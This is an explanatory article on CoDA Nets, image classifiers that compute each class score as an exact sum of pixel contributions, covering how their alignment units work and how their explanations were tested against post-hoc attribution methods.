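# Convolutional Dynamic Alignment Networks: image classifiers built to explain their own decisions

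## Explaining an image classifier's decision as a sum of input contributions

A Convolutional Dynamic Alignment Network, or CoDA Net, is a neural network that classifies images and computes each class score as an exact sum of contributions from individual pixels. Moritz Böhle, Mario Fritz and Bernt Schiele introduced the design in *Convolutional Dynamic Alignment Networks for Interpretable Classifications*, presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in June 2021. They followed it with a longer paper, *Optimising for Interpretability*, released as a preprint in September 2021 and published in *IEEE Transactions on Pattern Analysis and Machine Intelligence* in June 2023. "Alignment" in the name means that a list of weights points in the same direction as the input, and is unrelated to human values.

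### Contributions in a linear model

An image classifier takes in a list of pixel values, returns a score for each class, and predicts the class with the highest score. Here, explaining a prediction means stating which parts of the image raised or lowered the score, and by how much.

For a linear classifier that statement comes free. Each class has one fixed weight per pixel, and the score is the sum of every weight times its pixel value. Take an image of only two pixels, with brightness 0.8 and 0.5, and suppose the weights for the class "goldfinch" are 3 and −2. The score is then

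3 × 0.8 + (−2) × 0.5 = 2.4 − 1.0 = 1.4.

The first pixel contributed 2.4 in favour of goldfinch and the second contributed 1.0 against it. These two contributions make up the whole score. For a real image, colouring each contribution at its pixel's location, red for positive and blue for negative, produces a contribution map.

A pixel's contribution is how much it adds to the score as it stands, whereas its weight is how much the score would move if the pixel changed. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) accept the product of weight and value as a sensible measure for linear systems, but they point out that if black has the value 0, the map for a classifier that correctly recognises a black ball on a white background will never include the ball.

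The larger problem is that linear classifiers are too limited to classify photographs well. A goldfinch can appear anywhere in the frame and face either way, and one fixed set of weights per class cannot account for all these variations.

### ReLU networks are linear for any one image

Many modern image classifiers stack linear layers with a simple switch between them, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which passes a positive number on unchanged and turns a negative number into zero. For any one image, each switch is either on or off. If one freezes the switches in that state, only linear steps remain and the whole network collapses to

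y(x) = M(x)x + b(x).

Here x is the list of pixel values, y(x) is the list of class scores, and M(x) is a matrix with one row of weights per class. The remainder b(x) comes from the network's bias terms, the constants that its layers add. Both M and b depend on the image, because a different image can flip some of the switches.

A toy network shows the effect. It has two hidden units, h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 0.3) and h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), and its score is 2h₁ + 5h₂.

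| Image (x₁, x₂) | Units switched on | Effective weights | Contributions | Bias remainder | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.5) | h₁ | (2, 2) | 1.6 and 1.0 | −0.6 | 2.0 |
| (0.2, 0.7) | h₁ and h₂ | (−3, 7) | −0.6 and 4.9 | −0.6 | 3.7 |

The network's parameters are the same in both rows, but the first pixel counts in favour of the class in one image and against it in the other. Böhle and colleagues call this property dynamic linearity, meaning that the output is the input multiplied by a matrix that itself depends on the input.

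As long as no switch flips, the network is a linear function, so the gradient of a class score (its rate of change with respect to each pixel) is exactly that class's row of M(x). Any deep learning library can compute this gradient in one backward pass. Multiplying it by the image, entry by entry, gives the contribution map known as Input×Gradient.

Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, proved that for a ReLU network without bias terms these contributions add up to the score exactly. Doubling the input to such a network doubles its output, and for any function that scales this way, the gradient times the input equals the output. If the network has bias terms, recovering the score requires adding a second sum, of each bias times the gradient of the score with respect to it. This second sum can be large, so a map that leaves it out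 can miss much of the score. Srinivas and Fleuret observed that the implicit biases from batch normalisation, a standard rescaling step between layers, are often much larger than the explicit ones. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review, mentions a model that reached more than 30% accuracy on the 100 classes of the CIFAR-100 test set using its bias term alone.

### Why the maps are noisy

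Ordinary networks already come with a contribution map that is exact up to the bias, but the map is hard to interpret. Böhle's doctoral thesis, *Towards Designing Inherently Interpretable Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (2024), shows such maps for three standard networks (VGG-19, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121) on photographs of an indigo bunting and a peacock. In these maps, red and blue specks are scattered over the picture.

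The specks have several proposed explanations, which may all be partly right. Smilkov and colleagues suspected that the gradient itself fluctuates sharply. They changed an image in small steps into another that looked identical to a human. The network classified every step correctly, but the gradient for a single pixel changed significantly along the way. This is consistent with *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues, 2017), which shows that in plain ReLU networks the correlation between the gradients at two typical inputs halves with each additional layer, until the gradients resemble white noise. Connections that skip layers slow this decay. However, the proof covers networks with random starting weights, and Balduzzi and colleagues expected the effect to lessen in training, so it is only weak evidence about trained classifiers.

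*Learning how to explain neural networks* (Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues, 2017) found that even a linear model's contribution map can be mostly made up of contributions that cancel in the score. Suppose a two-pixel image is the sum of a signal, which appears only in the first pixel, and a distractor, which adds the same amount to both. To report the strength of the signal, the model needs weights of (1, −1), which subtract the second pixel from the first and so remove the distractor. If the signal is 0.5 and the distractor is 2, the image is (2.5, 2). The score is correct, at 2.5 − 2 = 0.5, but the contribution map is (2.5, −2). Almost all of it comes from the distractor, whose contributions of 2 and −2 cancel only when summed.

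The map in this example is accurate, since the model did use the second pixel, subtracting its value. But it will mislead a person who wants to know where the signal is. Kindermans and colleagues also examined the neurons of VGG-16, an older image classifier, and found that a direction learned from data captured more of the information in a neuron's input than the neuron's own weight vector did. They took this as a sign that deep networks use much of their weights to cancel distractors.

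Multiplying by the image can also make a map seem to explain the classifier better than it does. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained classifier's learned weights with random ones, block by block from the top. In the Input×Gradient map for a photograph of a junco, the bird's outline remained visible after they had randomised several blocks, because the outline came from the photograph. But the signs of the contributions became unrelated to the original signs almost at once.

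In their first paper, Böhle and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that the contributions of ReLU networks do not seem to represent the learned parameters well. That seems a little too strong, because the signs did respond and the sum is exact up to the bias. Böhle's thesis describes the contributions more carefully, as very noisy and hard for people to understand. The CoDA design addresses the criticism in the thesis.

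The SmoothGrad method of Smilkov and colleagues reduces the noise in an explanation map by adding random noise to the image many times and averaging the resulting maps. The average is cleaner, but it no longer describes the computation for the original image alone. Smoothing also doesn't explain where the noise in the maps comes from, and *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still treats it as uncertain whether that noise reflects features of the model or a limitation of the method.

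### Post-hoc and inherent explanations

SmoothGrad is a post-hoc explanation method, meaning that it explains a finished model that wasn't designed or trained to provide explanations. Such methods are appealing because engineers can build the most accurate classifier they can and explain it later, and a method that worked would work for every existing model. Böhle and colleagues compared the contribution maps of CoDA Nets with eight post-hoc methods, including the plain gradient and Input×Gradient.

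Three of those six treat the classifier as a black box and measure how its output changes when the image is altered. Occlusion covers one patch of the image at a time and records how far the class score falls. RISE hides many random parts of the image and averages the masks, weighting each by the class score of the parts left visible. LIME switches image regions on and off and fits a small linear model to the classifier's outputs. These methods need many runs of the classifier per image. They also assume that the classifier's behaviour on images with missing parts, which it was not trained on, indicates how it behaves on normal images.

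The other three methods use the network's internal computations. Grad-CAM weights the feature maps of a late convolutional layer by the gradient of the class score and adds them up, which gives a coarse map of regions. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline image (often plain black) to the actual image, then multiplies the average by the difference between the two images. DeepLIFT compares every unit's activation with its activation on a reference image and passes the differences back to the pixels by fixed rules.

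Each of these methods requires choices that the classifier itself does not determine, and those choices affect the explanation. Srinivas and Fleuret give a small example for Integrated Gradients. Their function equals x₁ + 3x₂ when both inputs are at most 1 and 3x₁ + x₂ when both are above 1. With a baseline of zero, the method assigns x₁ and x₂ attributions of 10 and 6 at (4, 4), but 2.5 and 3.5 at (1.5, 1.5). x₁ therefore appears more important at the first point and x₂ at the second, although the function equals 3x₁ + x₂ at both. This happens because the path from the baseline passes through the region where the function equals x₁ + 3x₂, a formula that applies to neither point.

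It is hard to know which post-hoc method to believe because the true reasons for a network's decision are unknown. Böhle's thesis describes a later test that avoids this problem. He and his co-workers arranged networks so that certain parts of the image could not influence a given score, and some popular methods still assigned importance to those parts.

An inherent explanation avoids the guesswork because it consists of quantities that the model used to compute its output. Researchers had tried to build such explanations into models before CoDA Nets. Self-explaining neural networks, from 2018, multiply input features by weights that depend on the input, but an ordinary neural network produces those weights all at once and remains unexplained. BagNets, from 2019, score small patches of the image separately and add up the results, so each patch has a known contribution, but the model cannot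 relate distant parts of the image to each other. Prototype networks compare parts of an image with typical parts from the training set and feed the similarities into a linear layer. This last step is transparent, but the network that computes the similarities is not, and its results often differ from a person's judgement.

### Two demands on an explanation

In *B-cos Networks* (2022), a follow-up to the CoDA work, Böhle, Fritz and Schiele say that an explanation must summarise the model's computation faithfully and be interpretable to a person. Böhle's thesis adds that the model should still classify well, which earlier inherently interpretable models had not always done.

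Dynamic linearity makes the explanation faithful, provided that the weights are the ones the network actually applied. Contributions that add up to the exact score are not enough, because different weights can produce the same score. In the goldfinch example, the weights (3, −2) gave a score of 1.4, but (1, 1.2) would have given the same score for that image, as would infinitely many other pairs. ReLU networks meet the condition except for the bias remainder, and a network whose output is M(x)x with nothing added meets it completely. Even then, the map shows only which weights the network applied to this image, not how it arrived at them, which is complicated in a deep network.

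The equation y = M(x)x can hold even when the rows of M(x) are hard to read, because it places no limit on what they look like. Training rewards a correct score, whatever weights produce it. The weights (1, −1) in the distractor example do their task perfectly, yet they lie at about 84 degrees to the image (2.5, 2), nearly a right angle, and look nothing like the signal. Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2023) point out more generally in *Holistically Explainable Vision Transformers* that a dynamic linear summary can be accurate without being interpretable, and they give ReLU networks as the example.

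CoDA Nets are also designed to make the weights resemble the input. Each unit computes its own weight vector from the input it receives, and the design caps that vector's length. This prevents a unit from reaching a high output through large weights that mostly cancel, so its weights have to point in nearly the same direction as the input. Training for accurate classification therefore also pushes the weights towards patterns that a person can recognise in the image.

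## How dynamic alignment units and networks work

The building block of a CoDA Net is the dynamic alignment unit, or DAU. Like a single filter in an ordinary convolutional network, it takes in a patch of the image or of an earlier layer's output and returns one number. An ordinary filter applies the same learned weights to every patch, but a DAU computes a weight vector from each patch and then applies it to that patch.

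### The unit and its bound

For an input x with d entries, Böhle and colleagues define the unit as

DAU(x) = g(ABx + b)ᵀx = w(x)ᵀx.

Training sets the matrices A and B and the vector b. B reduces the d entries of the input to r numbers, and A expands these back to d numbers. Adding b gives a vector u with as many entries as the input. The function g rescales u without changing its direction, which gives the weight vector w(x). The unit then multiplies each weight by the matching input entry and adds up the products to get its output.

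The first paper uses two versions of g. L2 scaling divides u by its length ‖u‖, so the weight vector always has length 1. The squashing function then shortens the vector further:

L2(u) = u / ‖u‖

SQ(u) = L2(u) × ‖u‖² / (1 + ‖u‖²).

Squashing turns a u of length 5 into a weight vector of length 0.96, and a u of length 0.5 into one of length 0.2. A unit's output can therefore stay close to zero when u is short, whereas L2 scaling stretches even a very short u to length 1.

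Böhle and colleagues took the squashing function from capsule networks, an earlier design in which each group of neurons, called a capsule, outputs a vector whose length indicates whether an object or part is present. A capsule passes its vector to later layers, whereas a DAU uses its vector only as weights for its own input and outputs a single number.

The dot product of two vectors equals the product of their lengths times the cosine of the angle between them. Since w(x) is never longer than 1,

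DAU(x) = ‖w(x)‖ ‖x‖ cos∠(w(x), x) ≤ ‖x‖.

The output equals ‖x‖ only if the weight vector has length 1 and points in the same direction as the input x. With L2 scaling, this happens when ABx + b is a positive multiple of x. If b is zero, x is then an eigenvector of AB, meaning that AB stretches or shrinks x without turning it. With squashing, the weight vector always has length less than 1, so the output can approach ‖x‖ but not reach it.

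The output cannot exceed ‖x‖ for any choice of A, B and b. Once the weight vector is close to its maximum length, training can raise the output for a given input only by turning the vector towards that input.

The vector b resembles the bias terms in ReLU networks, which leave part of the output unattributed to the input. Here, however, b changes the weights w(x), which then multiply the input, so the input contributions still add up to the whole output.

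A DAU outputs a weighted sum of the entries of its input x, but it is not linear in x because it also computes the weights from x. A CoDA Net therefore does not need ReLUs between its layers.

### A unit with two inputs

As an illustration, take a unit with two inputs, L2 scaling and b = 0, and let AB be the identity matrix, which returns every vector unchanged. The input x = (3, 4) has length 5, so the weight vector is (0.6, 0.8). The output is

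0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 1.8 + 3.2 = 5,

the highest value possible for this input. The first entry contributed 1.8 and the second 3.2.

In a DAU, an entry's contribution can differ from the effect of setting that entry to zero, because changing the input also changes the weights. The first entry contributes 1.8, but setting it to zero lowers the output by only 1, from 5 to 4, since the unit computes new weights, (0, 1), for the input (0, 4). Setting the second entry to zero instead lowers the output by 2, to 3, although that entry contributes 3.2. In a linear model with fixed weights and no bias, the contribution and the effect are always equal.

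The contribution map of a whole CoDA Net splits up the score for one image exactly, but it can't be used to predict how the score would change if someone covered part of the image. Finding that out requires running the network again.

The unit in this example would also be useless for recognition, because with the identity matrix every input is perfectly aligned with its own weights and the output is just the input's length. Suppose AB instead keeps the first entry and sets the second to zero. The weights for (3, 4) are now (1, 0) and the output is 3, whereas the input (5, 0), which has the same length, still gives 5. The output now depends on how closely the input resembles a stored direction.

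### What a unit of limited rank learns

The rank of AB is the number of independent directions it can output, and the shapes of A and B limit it to at most r. When r is smaller than d, AB therefore can't be the identity matrix. Splitting the matrix into A and B also reduces the number of parameters. For a 784-pixel image and a rank of 3, A and B together hold 4,704 numbers, compared with 614,656 for one full matrix.

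If training only maximises the unit's average output over a set of inputs, the unit has to use its few directions for the patterns that occur most often. Böhle and colleagues relate this to principal component analysis (PCA), a standard method for finding the few directions that capture most of the variation in a dataset.

The link between DAUs and PCA is easiest to see with L2 scaling and b = 0. The weight vector then always lies in the r-dimensional space of vectors that AB can return. The direction in this space closest to x is the direction of x's projection onto the space, and a unit that uses this direction outputs the length of the projection. The best unit is therefore the one whose space gives the largest total projection length over all inputs. PCA, without first subtracting the mean, finds the space with the largest total *squared* projection length, which makes it the best space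 for reconstructing the inputs, including their size. The DAU's weights have to match only the angle of each input, because g discards the length of u.

Böhle and colleagues illustrated the effect with three images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They trained a single DAU of rank 3, with b = 0, to maximise its output on 3,072 noisy samples of these images. The eigenvectors of the trained AB showed the three original digits without the noise. This is expected because random noise is spread evenly over all 784 pixel dimensions, so any three directions can capture only about 0.4% of it. However, the test was favourable because it had exactly as many patterns as the unit could store. Photographs contain far more patterns, and the result doesn't show which of them a unit would keep.

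For classification, one can run several DAUs side by side, one for each class, and train each to give a high output for its own class and a low output for the others. The weights then have to capture frequent patterns that also distinguish the classes.

Böhle's thesis shows the weights of such a model, trained on noisy MNIST digits, for several images of a 3. The weights change with each image, following the strokes of that 3 and leaving out the background noise. The model mistook one of these images for a 5. That 3 had an extended stroke at the top, where the weights were negative, so the explanation pointed to a plausible cause of the error.

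### Collapsing the layers into one matrix

A single layer of DAUs is limited in much the same way as a linear classifier, so a CoDA Net stacks several convolutional layers. Each DAU slides over the image like an ordinary filter. Its parameters A, B and b stay the same at every location, but its weight vector changes with the contents of the patch.

In practice, networks with L2 scaling or squashing also share one matrix B among all DAUs in a layer. Böhle explains that without sharing, rescaling the weight vectors had led to long training times and high memory use. Sharing B restricts the units, because it reduces their input to the same r numbers for the whole layer. The more efficient eDAU of the journal paper avoids this restriction.

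All the DAUs of a layer together multiply the layer's input by a matrix. Each row of this matrix holds the weights of one DAU at one location, with zeros for everything outside its patch. For a network with three layers, the computation is

a₁ = W₁(x)x, a₂ = W₂(a₁)a₁, y(x) = W₃(a₂)a₂.

Since no other operation comes between the matrices, one can multiply them together:

W(x) = W₃(a₂)W₂(a₁)W₁(x), and therefore y(x) = W(x)x.

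However many layers the network has, its class scores for one image are a single matrix times that image. The contributions to class j are

sⱼ(x) = [W(x)]ⱼᵀ ⊙ x,

where [W(x)]ⱼ is row j of the matrix and ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. Adding up the colour channels at each pixel gives the contribution map. Stopping the product at an earlier layer gives a map for any unit inside the network in the same way.

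Software can obtain one row of the matrix with a single backward pass, without building the whole matrix, if it treats the layer matrices as constants while computing the gradient, as Böhle describes. Böhle and colleagues therefore describe the map as Input×Gradient with the dynamic matrices held fixed.

Holding the weights fixed changes the contributions. Another illustrative unit, again with L2 scaling and b = 0, has an AB that leaves the first entry unchanged and doubles the second. For x = (3, 2), ABx is (3, 4) and the weights are (0.6, 0.8), so the contributions are 1.8 and 1.6 and the output is 3.4. An ordinary gradient also accounts for how the weights change with the input. Multiplied by x, it gives about 2.38 and 1.02, which also add up to 3.4 but do not come from the weights the unit applied.

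### Why every layer has to align

The bound on each unit also limits the output of the whole network. The network's limit can be higher than ‖x‖ because several units can each output the full length of the same input. For example, if two units in the first layer align perfectly with the input (3, 4), each outputs 5. Their outputs form the vector (5, 5), which has length 7.07, so a perfectly aligned unit in the second layer outputs 7.07. Training cannot raise the network's limit, which depends only on the input, the number of units and how they are connected.

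If the weights of both first-layer units are instead at 60 degrees to the input, each unit outputs only 2.5, because the cosine of 60 degrees is 0.5. Even a perfectly aligned second-layer unit then reaches only 3.54. If the second layer is also 60 degrees off, the output drops to 1.77, a quarter of the maximum. An ordinary network could make up for a weak signal with larger weights in the second layer, but a DAU's weight vector cannot be longer than 1, so later layers cannot recover the loss.

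To score many images of a class highly, the network therefore needs weights that match what those images have in common, in its early layers as well as its last. A well-aligned unit in the second layer gives each first-layer unit a weight roughly proportional to its output, so the first-layer weights that best match the image count most in the combined matrix W(x).

The later B-cos networks rely on the same argument, and *B-cos GNNs* (2026) extends them to data in the form of graphs.

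The argument shows what a network needs to reach its maximum score, but a classifier can be accurate with much lower scores. How strongly training pushes towards alignment therefore depends on the loss function.

### The training loss and the temperature

CoDA Nets use binary cross-entropy, a loss that treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. The sigmoid function σ turns each class score into a probability. The loss is high if the correct class has a low probability or a wrong class has a high one, so training pushes the correct score up and all the others down.

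*B-cos Networks* uses the same loss and gives this direct push towards large outputs as the reason. Softmax cross-entropy, the more common loss for classifiers, depends only on the differences between the scores, so a network can reduce it by lowering the scores of the wrong classes without producing a high score for the right one.

One drawback of binary cross-entropy is that it saturates. Once the probability of the correct class is close to 1, a higher score barely reduces the loss. If a CoDA Net classifies the training images correctly with large outputs, the gradient almost disappears, and further training barely improves alignment. This can happen while the weights are still poorly aligned, because a deep network's maximum output can be far above what the loss requires.

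Böhle and colleagues therefore divide the output by a constant T, the temperature. The loss for an image x with labels y is

BCE(σ(W(x)x / T + b₀), y).

The fixed bias b₀ shifts the probabilities but is not part of W(x)x, so the contribution map still accounts for all of W(x)x.

To see the effect of T, suppose the output for the correct class is 10 and ignore b₀. With T = 1, the probability is 0.99995, and a small increase in the output reduces the loss by only about 0.00005 times that increase. With T = 10, the probability is 0.73, and the loss falls by about 0.027 times the increase, nearly 600 times as fast. Training with the larger T therefore continues to raise the output, and because of the bound, it does so mainly by improving alignment.

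Dividing by T would not have this lasting effect in an ordinary network, because the network could cancel it by making its last layer's weights T times larger. CoDA Nets can use large values of T. In Böhle's thesis, the model for TinyImageNet, a dataset of small photographs in 200 classes, used T = 6,400. The localisation tests in both papers measure how much a higher temperature improves the maps.

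Because W(x) is available during training, one can also influence the maps more directly by adding a penalty on the absolute values of its entries to the loss. Böhle and colleagues present this as an alternative to adjusting the temperature, and found that it made the weights sparser and the maps sharper. A higher temperature encourages weights that match the input more closely, whereas the penalty encourages explanations that use fewer pixels, whether or not the remaining weights look more like the image.

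### Six channels for each pixel

The bound also creates a bias towards bright pixels. A DAU's output can't exceed the length of its input, so a bright patch can produce a higher output than a dark one. A black pixel has red, green and blue values of (0, 0, 0), so it can't contribute anything. Smilkov and colleagues described this problem using the example of a black ball.

To reduce this bias, Böhle and colleagues add the negative of the image as three more channels and encode each pixel as

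[r, g, b, 1 − r, 1 − g, 1 − b],

with all values between 0 and 1. Black becomes (0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1) and white becomes (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0), and both now have length 1.73. The encoding does not make all pixels equal, though. A medium grey has the value 0.5 in all six channels and a length of only 1.22, so pixels with extreme values still have an advantage.

*B-cos Networks* gives a second reason for the six channels. In the usual encoding, a dark red (0.4, 0, 0) and a bright red (0.8, 0, 0) point in the same direction and differ only in length, so weights that match the input by angle cannot distinguish them. With six channels, the two reds become (0.4, 0, 0, 0.6, 1, 1) and (0.8, 0, 0, 0.2, 1, 1), which point in different directions. Every colour now has its own direction, so the weights in W(x) can be translated back into colours and viewed as a picture.

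Böhle and colleagues also tried replacing the fixed encoding with a learned one, a trained function that converts each small patch of the image into a list of numbers. Accuracy and interpretability were similar. However, the contributions then belong to the entries of these lists rather than to pixels, and the decomposition doesn't explain how the learned function computed those entries.

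## Tests of accuracy and of the explanations

To be useful, CoDA Nets have to classify images about as well as ordinary networks, and their contribution maps have to be better explanations than those from post-hoc methods. Böhle, Fritz and Schiele tested both in their two papers, mostly on small photographs.

### Classification accuracy

All the CoDA Nets in the first paper have nine convolutional layers of DAUs, followed by a step that adds up each class's scores over all positions in the image. Böhle and colleagues trained them in four sizes, with 8, 28, 48 and 62 million parameters. The networks differ mainly in the number and rank of the units in each layer. None of them uses residual connections, dropout or batch normalisation, which are common aids to training.

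The comparison networks below are ResNets, a widely used family with connections that skip layers, and WideResNets, which have more filters per layer. "Augmented" means the network trained on randomly altered copies of the images. All the CoDA Nets listed use squashing.

| Dataset | CoDA Nets | Comparison networks |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 93.2% (small, raised T); 96.5% (medium, augmented) | 93.6% (ResNet-56); 95.8% (WideResNet-28-2, augmented) |
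| TinyImageNet (200 classes) | 54.4% (extra large); 58.4% (extra large, augmented) | 56.6% (ResNet-110); 63.8% (WideResNet-40-20) |
| ImageNet (first 100 classes) | 76.5% (large, augmented) | 79.16% (ResNet-50, augmented, best of four runs) |

Böhle and colleagues describe the accuracy on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet as on par with ResNets and with the older VGG networks. On CIFAR-10 this is fair. The small model is 0.4 percentage points behind the ResNet, and the medium one, trained with the penalty on W(x) instead of a raised temperature, is 0.7 points ahead of the WideResNet. Both are far ahead of self-explaining neural networks, the earlier interpretable design, which reached 78.5%. (The journal paper attributes the figure of 93.6% to ResNet-110, a deeper network.)

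On TinyImageNet, the claim depends on the baseline. The CoDA Net trained with data augmentation is 1.8 points ahead of ResNet-110, but the version trained without it is 2.2 points behind, and the WideResNet beats both CoDA Nets by more than 5 points. Böhle and colleagues list a ResNet-34 at 52.0% and a VGG-16 at 52.2%, but they took these figures from a Stanford course report and a web page, so beating them is weak evidence.

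The ImageNet comparison is the most informative because both kinds of network were trained in exactly the same way. The worst of the four ResNet-50 runs reached 78.7%, 2.2 points more than the CoDA Net. Böhle and colleagues call the results comparable, but the gap is too large to call them "on par". They note that long training times kept them from tuning the CoDA architecture or training it on all of ImageNet.

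The comparisons date from 2021, and Böhle and colleagues included the published figures only as a gauge, not to survey the best classifiers of the time. They measured the quality of the explanations on the CIFAR-10 model with 93.2% accuracy and the TinyImageNet model with 54.4%, not on the more accurate augmented models.

### The localisation test

A test of explanations needs some substitute for the unknown right answer. Böhle and colleagues arranged nine images of different classes in a 3×3 grid and gave the whole grid to the network as one image. The evidence for "goldfinch" should then lie mostly in the part of the grid that shows the goldfinch. The score for a class c is

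s_c = (positive attribution for c within its own image) / (positive attribution for c in the whole grid).

If the positive contributions to the goldfinch score add up to 40, and 30 of that comes from the goldfinch image, the map scores 0.75. A perfect map scores 1, and a map that spreads its positive values evenly over the grid scores 1/9, or about 0.11.

The grids contained only the images the network classified most confidently, 500 from CIFAR-10 and 250 from TinyImageNet. Böhle and colleagues argue that a map can hardly single out an image that the network fails to recognise even when it is shown alone. Every method explained the same grids, so the selection doesn't favour any of them. But it leaves out uncertain and misclassified images, for which people may need explanations most. In *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024), Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth raise this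 objection to a later paper by Böhle, Fritz and Schiele, which used the 250 most confidently classified images in a different test.

On both datasets, the CoDA Nets' contribution maps scored higher than every post-hoc method applied to the same network. The CIFAR-10 comparison excluded RISE and LIME because their default settings did not work well on such small images.

Post-hoc methods might do badly on CoDA Nets because they were designed for ordinary networks, so Böhle and colleagues also applied them to a pre-trained ResNet-56 with an accuracy of 93.39%. The CoDA Net's own maps still scored higher than any of the post-hoc maps for the ResNet. However, this comparison changes the network as well as the explanation. In the journal paper, Böhle and colleagues warn that a difference in localisation between two models may mean that one has learned more robust and class-specific features, not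 that its explanations are better.

The training loss also affects the localisation score. In *How to Probe*, Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025) trained new final layers on top of frozen networks and found that binary cross-entropy gave better localisation than softmax cross-entropy across many networks and explanation methods. With softmax, adding the same weights to every class doesn't change any prediction, because the differences between the class scores stay the same.

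A grid with a goldfinch and a peacock shows how this changes an explanation. A network could have one detector for each bird, both of which output 1. If the final layer gives the two detectors weights of (2, 0) for the class "goldfinch" and (0, 2) for "peacock", all the evidence for "goldfinch" comes from the goldfinch image, and the localisation score is 1. Adding 3 to every weight gives (5, 3) and (3, 5). The softmax probabilities stay the same for every image, but the goldfinch image now supplies only 5 of the 8 units of evidence for "goldfinch", so the localisation score falls to 0.625. Binary cross-entropy would discourage the second set of weights, because a peacock on its own would produce a goldfinch score of 3.

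Gairola and colleagues constructed such a pair of equivalent final layers for a real network. On an example grid, the two layers gave localisation scores of 65.7% and 11.9%. CoDA Nets train with binary cross-entropy, while ResNets usually train with softmax cross-entropy, so some of the CoDA Net's lead over the ResNet-56 may come from the different loss. This difference doesn't affect the comparison of explanation methods on the same CoDA Net.

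### Localisation and faithfulness

A grid of nine photographs with hard edges between them is unlike anything in the training data, and the rest of the grid may influence the score for a class. *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2022) shows a grid with two dogs of different breeds. The network classified each dog correctly on its own, but in the grid, features of one dog also raised the score for the other's breed. A map that marks both dogs describes the network correctly but still loses points on the test.

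Rao and colleagues therefore designed DiFull, the stricter test mentioned earlier in which some parts of the input cannot influence a given score. The network processes each image in the grid separately, with its own classification head, so any importance that an explanation of one image's score assigns to the other images is certainly wrong.

On ordinary grids, the Input×Gradient maps of standard networks were poor, with positive values almost as likely to lie outside the correct image as inside it. In DiFull, Input×Gradient was nearly perfect because the gradient for a disconnected image is zero. Grad-CAM did well on ordinary grids but worse in DiFull, where Rao and colleagues had put two images of the same class in the grid. Grad-CAM marked both, even though only one could influence the score.

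Good localisation is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for faithfulness, since a method can localise well and still assign importance to something the network never used. A CoDA Net's contribution map would pass DiFull automatically, because W(x) is zero for disconnected pixels. However, as Rao and colleagues acknowledge, DiFull cannot show whether a map is correct within the right image.

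The localisation score also penalises speckled maps. It ignores negative values, so contributions of +10 and −10 on neighbouring pixels of the wrong image count as 10 units of misplaced evidence, although they cancel in the network's output. Rao and colleagues found that blurring the Input×Gradient maps of VGG-11 greatly improved their localisation, because the positive and negative specks cancelled and left positive values around the object. Blurring brought no such gain on ResNet-18, which they attribute to batch normalisation. Resolution may therefore explain some of the gap between CoDA Nets and noisier maps, though not for every network.

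Other comparisons in the test favoured the post-hoc methods. Grad-CAM normally explains only the last part of a network, which is an easier task. Rao and colleagues found that its lead over some other methods nearly disappeared when they applied all of them to the same layer. The CoDA Net's map traces the score back to the pixels and still localised better than Grad-CAM.

More recent results show that another attribution map can score higher than the exact decomposition. In *DAVE*, Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026) tested vision transformers built with the B-cos transform, the successor to the DAU. They computed the effective weights for 50 slightly rotated and noisy copies of an image, rotated the results back and averaged them. In their version of the grid test, which checks whether the location with the highest attribution falls in the correct region, the averaged map scored 84.0%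 and the model's own map scored 79.7%. For a second model, the scores were 88.4% and 87.7%.

The averaged map has the same drawback as SmoothGrad, so anyone who chose an explanation by its localisation score alone would get the less exact one.

The same experiment supports holding the dynamic weights fixed when computing a contribution map. Ordinary Input×Gradient, which also counts how the weights change with the input, scored only 55.7% on the first of these transformers.

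### Removing pixels

Another test checks whether the pixels with high contributions matter to the network. Böhle and colleagues ranked the pixels of an image by their contribution, removed more and more of them, and recorded the probability the network gave the correct class. If the ranking is good, the probability should fall quickly when the most important pixels are removed first. When the least important are removed first, it should stay steady for a long time, or even rise at first, because the first pixels removed counted against the class.

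Böhle and colleagues trust the pixel-removal test more when it removes the least important pixels first. Srinivas and Fleuret had pointed out that removing the most important pixels first creates artefacts in the regions that most influence the network's output.

The contribution maps of CoDA Nets did well in both versions of the pixel-removal test. When Böhle and colleagues removed the least important pixels first, only occlusion did about as well on CIFAR-10, which is to be expected because occlusion measures almost the same thing as the test. When they removed the most important pixels first, the probability fell faster with the contribution maps than with any other method, including occlusion. Occlusion measures the effect of each patch separately, so it can miss the combined effect of removing many patches.

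The test shows that the contributions give a useful ranking of which inputs can be removed with little effect on the network's output. The exact decomposition does not guarantee these results, because removing an input to a DAU also changes the DAU's weights.

The main weakness of pixel removal, which occlusion, RISE and LIME share, is that the probability may fall because the network lost important evidence or just because the damaged image is unlike those it was trained on. Hesse and colleagues add that the curves depend on how a network's confidence behaves in general, so they are unsuitable for comparing different networks. This weakens the comparison with the ResNet-56 here.

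Hesse and colleagues proposed an alternative that avoids both problems. They divided each image into 16 patches and fine-tuned the network on images, half of which had one patch missing, so that such images were no longer unusual. Then they deleted one patch at a time and checked whether the patches with the highest total attribution also caused the largest drops in the class score. They measured this with a rank correlation, which is 1 when the two rankings match perfectly and around 0 when they are unrelated.

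The test did not include CoDA Nets, but it did include a B-cos version of ResNet-50, which scored 0.314. On an ordinary ResNet-50, the best post-hoc method, a variant of Integrated Gradients, scored 0.255, and Input×Gradient scored 0.07. The B-cos explanation did better, but its ranking of patches still agreed only loosely with the effects of deleting them.

BagNet scored 0.797, far higher than any other model. Because it scores small patches separately, deleting one patch leaves most of the other scores unchanged, so the patch's contribution nearly matches the effect of deleting it. But scoring patches separately also lowers accuracy. After fine-tuning, BagNet classified 68.4% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 75.8% for the B-cos network.

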